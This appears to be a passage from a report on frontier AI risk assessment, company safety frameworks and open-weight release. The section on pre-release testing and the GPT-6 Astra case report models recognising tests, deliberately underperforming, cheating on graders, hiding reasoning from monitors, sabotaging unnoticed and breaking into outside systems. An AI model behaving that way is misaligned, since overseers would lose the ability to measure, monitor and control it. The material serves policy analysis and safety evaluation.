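Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a framework for models with open weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Columbia University, lists its six steps. Here they are with the example of scammers who clone a relative's voice:

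1. Specify the threat. Scammers phone older people in the voice of a grandchild and ask for money.
2. Work out the existing risk without the open model. Scammers may already use commercial voice software, or simply claim to be the grandchild on a bad line.
3. Look at the existing defences, such as banks that question unusual transfers.
4. Provide evidence of the marginal risk. Would the model lead to more scams, or more successful ones?
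5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. Banks might be able to extend their checks, or the calls might become too convincing for that to help.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier research on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. They also found that people often disagreed because their studies covered different steps of the framework. A researcher who shows that a model will explain something dangerous has done part of the fourth step, but can't tell whether the explanation adds to the risk without also doing the second.

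This approach stops developers and regulators from blaming a model for dangers that exist anyway, but its weakness is that the baseline moves. Each release becomes one of the "existing tools" against which people judge the next. If ten models in a row each raise an attacker's chances by 5%, each step looks minor, but together they raise the chances by 63%. Competing companies can keep raising the baseline for one another even if each behaves reasonably. The latest baseline is still the right one for a single release, because withholding a model that adds no risk protects nobody. Someone should also track the total increase since a fixed date, but a company deciding about its own product has little reason to do that.

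The comparison group in Hong and colleagues' trial had no AI, so the trial measured what AI adds to the internet rather than what a new model adds to the models people already have.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 people a year attempt some kind of attack, each with a 1% chance of success, so that on average one succeeds a year. A developer then releases a model that helps half of the attackers, raising their chance of success to 1.5%.

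| Situation | Calculation | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 × 1% | 1.00 |
| 50 attackers get help | 50 × 1% + 50 × 1.5% | 1.25 |
| Safeguards leave 10 with help | 90 × 1% + 10 × 1.5% | 1.05 |

The marginal risk without safeguards is 0.25 successes a year. With safeguards it is 0.05, which is the part that NIST would call residual risk. The general formula is:

added successes = attackers × basic chance × share who get help × (uplift − 1)

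Uplift is a multiple here, so a rise from 1% to 1.5% is an uplift of 1.5. To estimate harm, the developer multiplies the number of successes by the damage each one does. An extra 0.05 successes a year means an expected loss of $50 if each costs $1,000, and 500 expected deaths if each kills 10,000 people. This is the main reason developers worry so much about biological weapons even when the chance of success is tiny.

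The calculation is simple, but nobody can measure most of its inputs well. Intelligence agencies know of some would-be attackers, but nobody has a full count. The baseline chance of success is also unclear for attacks that have rarely or never happened. The share of attackers who get help from a model depends on how strong its safeguards are and whether attackers prefer another company's model. Monitoring data omit any misuse that the developer doesn't detect.

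Uplift is the only input that researchers can measure by experiment, but its plausible range is still wide. If the range from Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis applied to this attack, the figure of 1.25 could be anywhere from 0.87 to 1.81. Their estimate is for a typical laboratory task, not a complete attack, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The formula also assumes that the number of attackers stays the same. A model that makes an attack look feasible might tempt people who would not otherwise have tried. If 20 newcomers join and all get the model's help, they add 0.3 expected successes, more than the model added by helping the original 50. A trial with recruited volunteers can't detect this effect, because the researchers decide how many people take part.

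A developer won't be able to correct its estimate for rare attacks from experience after release, because distinguishing a rate of 1.25 successes a year from a rate of 1 with ordinary statistical confidence would take more than a century of records. Scams are much more common, so a developer might learn something useful within months if victims reported them reliably.

For severe harms, the final number depends mostly on the assumptions. The calculation is still useful because people have to state those assumptions and can see which ones matter. For example, assuming that 40 attackers will still get help despite the safeguards, rather than 10, makes the estimated added risk four times as large. NIST suggests leaving a "margin of safety" between the risk the developer estimates before release and the risk the model may actually present in use. It recommends a wider margin where the harm is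 more severe or the estimate less certain, but doesn't say how wide. Companies deal with the problem partly by setting capability thresholds, which let them act on a test result without estimating the number of attackers.

### What tests before release can miss

These tests are reliable only if a model behaves in them as it would in use, which is becoming harder to assume. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. A model that recognises a safety test might refuse a request that it would grant to an ordinary customer. It might also underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which would lead the developer to underestimate what an attacker could use it to do.

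Cheating can cause the opposite error. If a model finds the answer key or a flaw in the grading software, its score will overstate its ability. The problem is common enough that the US testing centre has published a research post on cheating in AI agent evaluations.

Testers can respond by making tests look more like ordinary use, by reading the model's written reasoning for signs that it has detected the test, and by training it further on the task so that it is less likely to perform below its ability. These measures help, but none of them proves that a model showed its full ability. A low score on a dangerous task is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability than it was when models couldn't distinguish tests from ordinary use.

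Trials with human participants are also slow. Hong and colleagues' participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory, and the results came out six months later. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was still running. Running such a trial for every new model would delay each release by most of a year, so companies usually decide whether to release a model using faster but weaker evidence. A developer can run trials on its older models and use automated tests to estimate how much the new one differs, but this works only while the tests can still detect a difference.

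Attackers can keep trying to get past a model's safeguards after the developer's pre-release testing ends. A red team of 20 people working full time for two weeks puts in 1,600 hours. If a model has 100 million users and one in 10,000 of them spends an hour trying to get past the safeguards, that is 10,000 hours. Users also share what works, and they connect the model to new tools that didn't exist when the developer tested it. NIST therefore tells developers to repeat the assessment as new evidence comes in. In the EU, companies that have signed the Code of Practice must also keep their confidential Model Report up to date.

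Developers need realistic tests to find out what a model can do, but longer and more realistic tests carry their own risks, because a mistake can do more damage the more a test resembles the real world. In July 2026, for example, models still in testing broke into outside systems. Developers therefore have to treat a model as dangerous while they run these tests. NIST has since listed key practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation.

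## How company safety frameworks turn an assessment into a release decision

After testing a model, a company still has to decide whether to release it. Safety frameworks try to settle that decision in advance with "if-then" commitments. If a model reaches a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before release. For example, if a model could help a biology student make a known pathogen, the company might first have to install filters that block such requests and secure the model's weights against theft. It would have to delay the release if the filters weren't ready.

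A company that has committed not to move on to its next model without better safeguards has a reason to build them early. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023 with the AI testing nonprofit METR, calls such commitments "forcing functions". Committing in advance also makes it harder to explain away a bad result once a product is nearly finished.

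### What companies promised in Seoul

AI companies that signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 promised to follow if-then rules. They agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. They also agreed to check models against those thresholds, including before deployment, and to explain how they would keep the risks below them. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could do that.

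The remaining promises concern accountability. Companies must assign responsibility and resources internally, publish how they are carrying out the commitments, and explain what part outsiders such as governments play in the process. But the text contains no thresholds, so a company could keep every promise while setting a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years.

### Thresholds and the safeguards they trigger

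Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one the automation of research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might evade human control.

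The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are the easiest to compare:

| Company and level | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | "ASL-3" protections: filters, vetted access, continual red-teaming and stronger security |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use, plus advice to policymakers |
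| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Safeguards and security that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without a human | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind | Give actors with modest resources enough help to add severe expected harm | A reviewed argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release, plus basic protection against theft |

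OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures its threshold for new weapons against a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Fixed dates keep the baseline from rising with each release, as it would if the companies judged marginal risk against the latest models. OpenAI partly gives up this advantage at the next step, because its advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient.

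OpenAI's framework covers only severe harms, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so an incident could be catastrophic under the state's law and still fall below OpenAI's threshold.

Anthropic separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help create new biological weapons, it recommends security roughly equal to level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. That level should withstand most operations by the most capable states. Anthropic itself commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, a lower standard.

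Anthropic's research threshold shows how hard it is to define a capability precisely. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress reaches double its normal rate, meaning two years' progress in one, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. If computing power and better algorithms each normally bring a threefold gain in a year, a normal year multiplies effective computing by 9, and a year at double speed by 9 × 9, or 81. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

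### Who makes the decision

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with development and deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders without a financial stake in the company. The trust has no routine veto over releases, but it can demand an external review of a Risk Report, the assessment Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and it must approve the reviewers.

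OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. It can find that a model has crossed a threshold, ask for deeper tests or call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Google DeepMind leaves the decision to its "appropriate" corporate governance bodies, so an outsider can't tell from the framework which executive would have to refuse a release.

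In all three companies, the people who make the release decision are also responsible for the company's commercial success. A board can correct them, but it relies largely on information they supply. Anthropic and OpenAI each give employees a way to report breaches of the policy. Anthropic also shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 staff, which makes it harder for executives to publish a misleading version unnoticed.

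### Rival companies and the promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic unconditionally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company gave up that promise on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0.

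Anthropic justifies the change by pointing to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic writes that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The policy now promises delay in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model:

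- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

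Both promises cover only highly capable models, and a model counts as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Neither promise would cover a model that crossed only a biological threshold, though Anthropic would still have to apply the protections it has promised for that threshold. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company would be without a policy.

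The new policy adds requirements for cases where Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals impose similar risks anyway. The board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report, which must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors and describe what the company has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

OpenAI has a different rule for the same problem. It may lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. If the rival has almost no safeguards, nearly any safeguards would be more protective, so the judgement about overall risk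 becomes the main constraint. Google DeepMind warns more generally that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Anthropic's revised policy is probably a more accurate guide to what the company would do under pressure, which is somewhat useful to lawmakers who might otherwise have relied on the old promise to pause. But it is also a weaker constraint, because a promise to pause matters most when pausing would give a rival an advantage, and the revision removes the promise in most of those cases.

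### From test result to release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, four weeks after the first warning. It was the company's first release under the Critical level of its framework. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessment. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent, including in training.

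A model meets the Critical cyber threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in the tests that followed, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. That score alone couldn't settle the question, because Astra might have seen the answers in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

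Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. The model built a chain of attacks that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

The company then had to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the standard its framework sets. It gave two main results:

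| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses forbidden cyber requests when users try to get around its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tries to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its task | 56% of tests | No attempts |

OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky, and limits on access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. It released Astra on 3 September.

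Astra's refusal rate is a large improvement on Sol's, but it is hard to tell whether it is good enough. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and filters and monitoring might stop the attacker anyway. Still, OpenAI is supposed to identify a required level of effectiveness for each safeguard under the framework, and its announcement did not give one for refusals, so readers could not tell what result would have delayed Astra.

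The second test also needs some caution, because OpenAI's own results show that monitoring, one of the safeguards that justified the release, has become less reliable. The company's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. However, OpenAI found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

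The framework seems to have affected OpenAI's actions. The company delayed parts of Astra's development, restricted access and accepted monitoring that uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. It is uncertain how much of this came from the framework, because in July another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The most visible measure, a two-week pause in some training, followed that intrusion.

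### OpenAI's rewrite

The intrusion exposed a gap in OpenAI's pre-release safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company's monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all such training and tests with models at least as capable as Sol. It expects staff to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold before restarting it on 28 August.

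OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way and that OpenAI presented the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the breach.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its safety framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It also promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. When Astra approached that level, the company paused some activities and continued others under tighter controls. It then released the model using the 2025 definition of the threshold.

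OpenAI could argue that the safeguards it devised for Astra were the specification the framework required, and that it therefore kept its promise, since the halt would end as soon as the company decided what was sufficient. A stricter reader would expect OpenAI to publish a standard before judging the model. The wording permits both readings, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had already involved a similar argument over wording.

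Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks that July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which arranges its safeguards by stage: isolated environments for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misbehaviour for public release.

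### Other developers

xAI's framework of August 2025 is unusual in giving numbers. The company set itself a limit of fewer than one harmful answer in 20 on a test of restricted biological and chemical requests. It also required its models to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. The honesty limit shows that a number can be precise without being demanding.

In its February 2025 framework, Meta started from outcomes such as a mass-casualty attack and asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to bring one about. If so, and if Meta could not reduce the risk, it would stop development. If a model gave significant help without making the outcome possible, Meta would keep it inside the company until it had reduced the risk. Because the test for stopping development required a model to enable the outcome uniquely, a second model with the same ability might not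 meet it.

In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. Models below the yellow line can be released as usual, and those between the lines need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses a red line, its development or deployment should be suspended. The framework closely resembles the Western ones in structure. The laboratory is a research institute, and its framework does not bind Chinese companies.

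### How much the frameworks commit companies to do

The most detailed comparison of these policies is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

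Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and the best available practice was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best practice would have earned 75%. Companies could close much of that gap without a scientific breakthrough, for example by appointing a senior risk officer or involving internal auditors.

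These scores measure written commitments, not safety, so a careful company with a brief policy would score badly and a careless one could score well with an elaborate policy it ignores. Scoring also requires judgement, and the benchmark comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers. Anthropic's 34% is for its policy before the 2026 rewrite. The rewrite removed the promise to pause but added regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals against which the company grades its own progress.

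It is also not known how much the frameworks reduce risk in practice. Bengio and colleagues treat their effect as uncertain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the Astra case, a framework influenced a release, but one case can't show how often companies would accept a delay, especially when a public breach was already a reason to slow down.

Vague words in thresholds, such as "significantly" and "meaningful", leave companies room to decide that a model falls just short. This is a problem even for a company acting in good faith. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Safeguard standards can be just as vague. In *Our updated Preparedness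 Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the blog AI Lab Watch, judged the new version clearly better than the old one but underspecified, because its sections on safeguards did not specify how confident the company had to be.

Companies reply that precise tests go out of date. Anthropic dropped its fixed tests in 2024 because they might miss new dangers or be stricter than the risk required. OpenAI's experience with Astra supports this argument, since the company had reason to distrust an existing test and needed a new one within weeks. But the need to change tests doesn't explain why a company can't state how much evidence it would want before release.

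**No numerical limit on risk.** Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. An airline regulator can state a tolerable rate of accidents, but a typical AI framework uses words such as "severe" harm or an "acceptable" level. Even a rough numerical limit would show outsiders when a company had decided to accept more risk, which they may not notice when the limit is described only in words. This would be useful even though, as a company could reasonably object, nobody can estimate the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic well enough to compare it with a limit.

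Companies set the threshold, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. There are practical reasons for this, since companies know their models best and outsiders may lack the necessary access. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. But it requires full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information, or if the trust asks for a review.

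**Companies can easily amend their frameworks.** Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight, such as the trust's new power to demand external reviews, but others have reduced what the company must do. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed their security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that an attacker was more likely to get past the filters than to steal the model. In 2024 it found that it had completed some tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to give staff time for better tests.

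Both explanations are plausible, and a policy that never changed would soon be useless. But outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a retreat when the company proposes, approves and explains each change itself. Anthropic helps by publishing a list of changes with reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

The case for flexibility is strongest for testing methods, which have to change as models do, and weaker for what a company does after concluding that a model is dangerous. Uncertainty about measurement doesn't justify leaving that response open. The main argument for leaving it open is competition, which a company can't solve by rewriting its own policy.

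Competition is also a reason to put some of these promises into law, but companies don't necessarily use their best-known frameworks to comply with the law. Anthropic handles California's requirements in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal requirements alongside its Preparedness Framework, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Readers therefore have to check which document contains a promise to know whether it has legal force.

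## Staged, restricted and open-weight release

A company that judges a model too dangerous for general sale can still release it with restrictions. It can give access to a dozen security firms, sell the model to customers who pass a background check, or offer everyone a version that won't answer certain questions. The form of release determines which safeguards can work afterwards and whether the company can reverse its decision.

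### The range of options

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open. Only the developer can use a fully closed model. The next four levels are staged release, hosted access through an app or chatbot, access through an API (which lets customers' own software send requests to the model), and downloadable weights. The developer of a fully open system publishes the training data and code as well as the weights.

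The scale combines choices that a developer can make separately. A company can offer weights for download only to approved researchers, or it can open an API to the whole world. Staging, which OpenAI used for GPT-2, is a schedule for moving from one level to another. For misuse, these are the main options:

| Option | What the developer can still monitor, change or withdraw | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
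| Internal use | Everything, if the company monitors its own staff and models | Employees; outsiders may not know that the model exists |
| Trusted testers | Almost all use on its own servers; it can end a tester's access | A few organisations that the developer picks |
| Vetted customers | The same, often with looser safeguards for those who qualify | Organisations that apply and pass checks |
| Public service | Requests and answers, within its privacy promises; it can add filters, close accounts or replace the model for everyone | Anyone who can pay, where the company does business |
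| Downloadable weights | Only the copies it runs itself; it can publish a better version, but nobody has to adopt it | Anyone with suitable computers, permanently |

Control is imperfect even near the top of the table. Solaiman notes that approved users can share their screens or passwords, and that people who have the weights can send them to someone else. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a server before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Some companies also let API customers fine-tune a model, which gives them some of the freedom of having the weights.

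Restricting access has drawbacks besides lost sales. The developer decides who benefits, which adds to the power of the few rich companies that can build such models. Fewer outsiders can look for faults, and the people a model serves badly may not be allowed to test it.

### Claude Mythos and restricted access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access, among them Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their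 software before other companies had models with similar abilities. It also offered them up to $100 million in free use.

The software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* stressed instead that a private company now knew how to break into a large share of the world's software, and that thieves had more reason to steal its model.

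Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the first group had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. But the company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 100,000 did, the 200 organisations with access would be 0.2% of them.

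In the same post, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later, it released a model of this class to the public and called the new safeguards robust enough. Work on them was presumably well advanced by 2 June, but outsiders had little chance to examine the change of judgement before the release.

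Anthropic released the model in two forms. The public version, Claude Fable 5, came with safety classifiers. An older model answers instead when the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities by distillation. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in early use. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards, went only to the Glasswing partners.

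Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably defeats the safeguards. British government testers made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic expects that nobody can rule out such methods completely, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect. To help detect them, it keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including that of business customers, so customers lose some privacy.

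Both models ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, so access could be stopped at any time. Anthropic suspended both in June after a US export-control order, and customers regained access on 1 July.

In October Anthropic replaced the arrangement with three tiers of access for security professionals. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that Anthropic's public models still block most cyber work, while vetted customers face fewer blocks. OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted researchers, government partners and companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

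### What changes with open weights

Publishing Fable 5's weights would remove almost all of its protection. Anyone running the model on their own computer could leave out the classifiers, and nobody would keep a record of their requests.

Refusals built into the model last a little longer. Bengio and colleagues describe how users can train a model on harmful examples or undo its earlier safety training. Most people lack both the skill and the motive to do this, but once one person has done it, others can download the result. Attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

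Releasing a model's weights is irreversible in practice. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but motivated ones can get a copy elsewhere. If the developer discovers a flaw, it can release a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. The harm from a mistaken risk assessment may last only a few weeks if the developer hosts the model itself, but before releasing open weights it has to predict correctly how people will use the model for years, including with tools that don't exist yet.

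The most promising safeguard for open weights is to remove dangerous knowledge before release. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering harmful material out of the training data can resist malicious fine-tuning ten times as well as defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. Filtering works better against biological misuse than against cyberattacks, because the skills needed to find and fix a software flaw are largely the same as those needed to exploit it.

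A developer can also attack its own model before releasing it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it fine-tuned versions for harmful purposes and reported that they stayed below its High thresholds. This kind of test is much more informative than a refusal rate, although an attacker might have better training data or more patience than the company did.

### What open weights are good for

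Outside researchers with the weights can examine a model's internal workings, repeat one another's experiments and test changes that no API would allow. The more people examine a model, the more likely someone is to find its faults, though Bengio and colleagues caution that this isn't guaranteed. Much of the research on how easily safeguards can be removed depends on open-weight models.

Open models can help with privacy because a hospital can run one on its own machines and never send patient records to an AI company. A company that hosts a model may keep the data it receives for a time, as under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule.

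**Cost and competition.** Open weights let others build on an expensive model without paying to train it again. They can adapt it for uses that a large company might ignore, such as a minority language or medical notes. Rival hosts can sell access to the same model, which keeps prices down. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reported that Amazon's model cost a tenth as much to run on the company's coding test as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but passed 65% of the tasks, compared with 85% for Opus.

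**Independence.** A customer of a closed service can lose it overnight because of a price change, a new policy or a government order, as Anthropic's customers did in June. Mistral, a French developer, used this worry to pitch its latest model to businesses (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Nobody can take an open-weight model away from users who already have it, though they still depend on someone to train the next version.

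These benefits are easier to observe than the harms because companies, unlike criminals, describe how they use open models. Many people lack the hardware to run the largest models. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 1,000 gigabytes, far more memory than a home computer has. Users can rent suitable machines, so the memory requirement is a greater barrier to poor students than to organised crime.

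### Mistral Large 4 and Amazon Ergo

Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in stages. It opened a preview through its own API on 6 October 2026 and published the weights of an improved version at the end of the month. During the roughly three weeks between the two releases, it could still have withdrawn the model.

The main safety result in Mistral's announcement of the weights is that the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests in three sets of test prompts. By Mistral's measurements, that was the highest rate among open models; DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 51%. Mistral also reports that the model scored 51% on an index of the ability to find, reproduce and repair software flaws. The refusal rate applies to the model as Mistral shipped it, and someone who trained away the refusals would keep much of that ability. The risk therefore depends more on the model's ability than on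 its refusal rate.

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Amazon (2026) focused mainly on the model's coding performance, speed and cost, and on the control customers gain from having the weights. It published a separate model card. Amazon's safety framework, adopted in 2025, sets thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Because Ergo's weights are open, the most useful entry in the card would be a test of what the model can do after someone has tried hard to remove its safeguards.

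Both companies have signed the EU Code of Practice. If either model falls in the systemic-risk tier, the AI Office should also receive a confidential Model Report.

### How governments treat open weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights but did not rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, judge it against thresholds for marginal risk, and keep the ability to act. Its conclusion was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, which concerned models far less capable than those of 2026.

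Since then US policy has become more favourable to open-weight release. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, partly so that American ones would become the standard abroad, but let developers choose between open and closed release.

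The EU's exemption for open-source developers applies only if the licence lets people use, change and share the model freely. The Commission does not accept licences limited to research or non-commercial use. Models with systemic risk get no exemption, although their developers can't carry out some of the duties, such as monitoring use, as developers of closed models can. Under the Code of Practice, signatories need not meet its security standard for a model if a more capable one is already available for download, since there would be little reason to steal the less capable one.

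The American state laws make no general exception for open weights and do not forbid publishing them. California requires large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased" weights, wording that leaves them free to publish. The laws assign little responsibility after publication. Someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model will rarely count as a frontier developer, and the original developer may never learn of the change.

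Large 4 also shows how much a model's legal treatment depends on the compute thresholds. It uses only 49 billion of its parameters for each token, so the rule of thumb for training compute gives 6 × 49 billion, or about 2.9 × 10^11 operations per token. At that rate, the main training run would pass the EU threshold after 34 trillion tokens and the American one after 340 trillion. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. Mistral's later reinforcement learning would add to the total, but a model of this design could easily fall in the EU's strictest tier and outside all three state laws.

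### Whether a few months' delay is worth having

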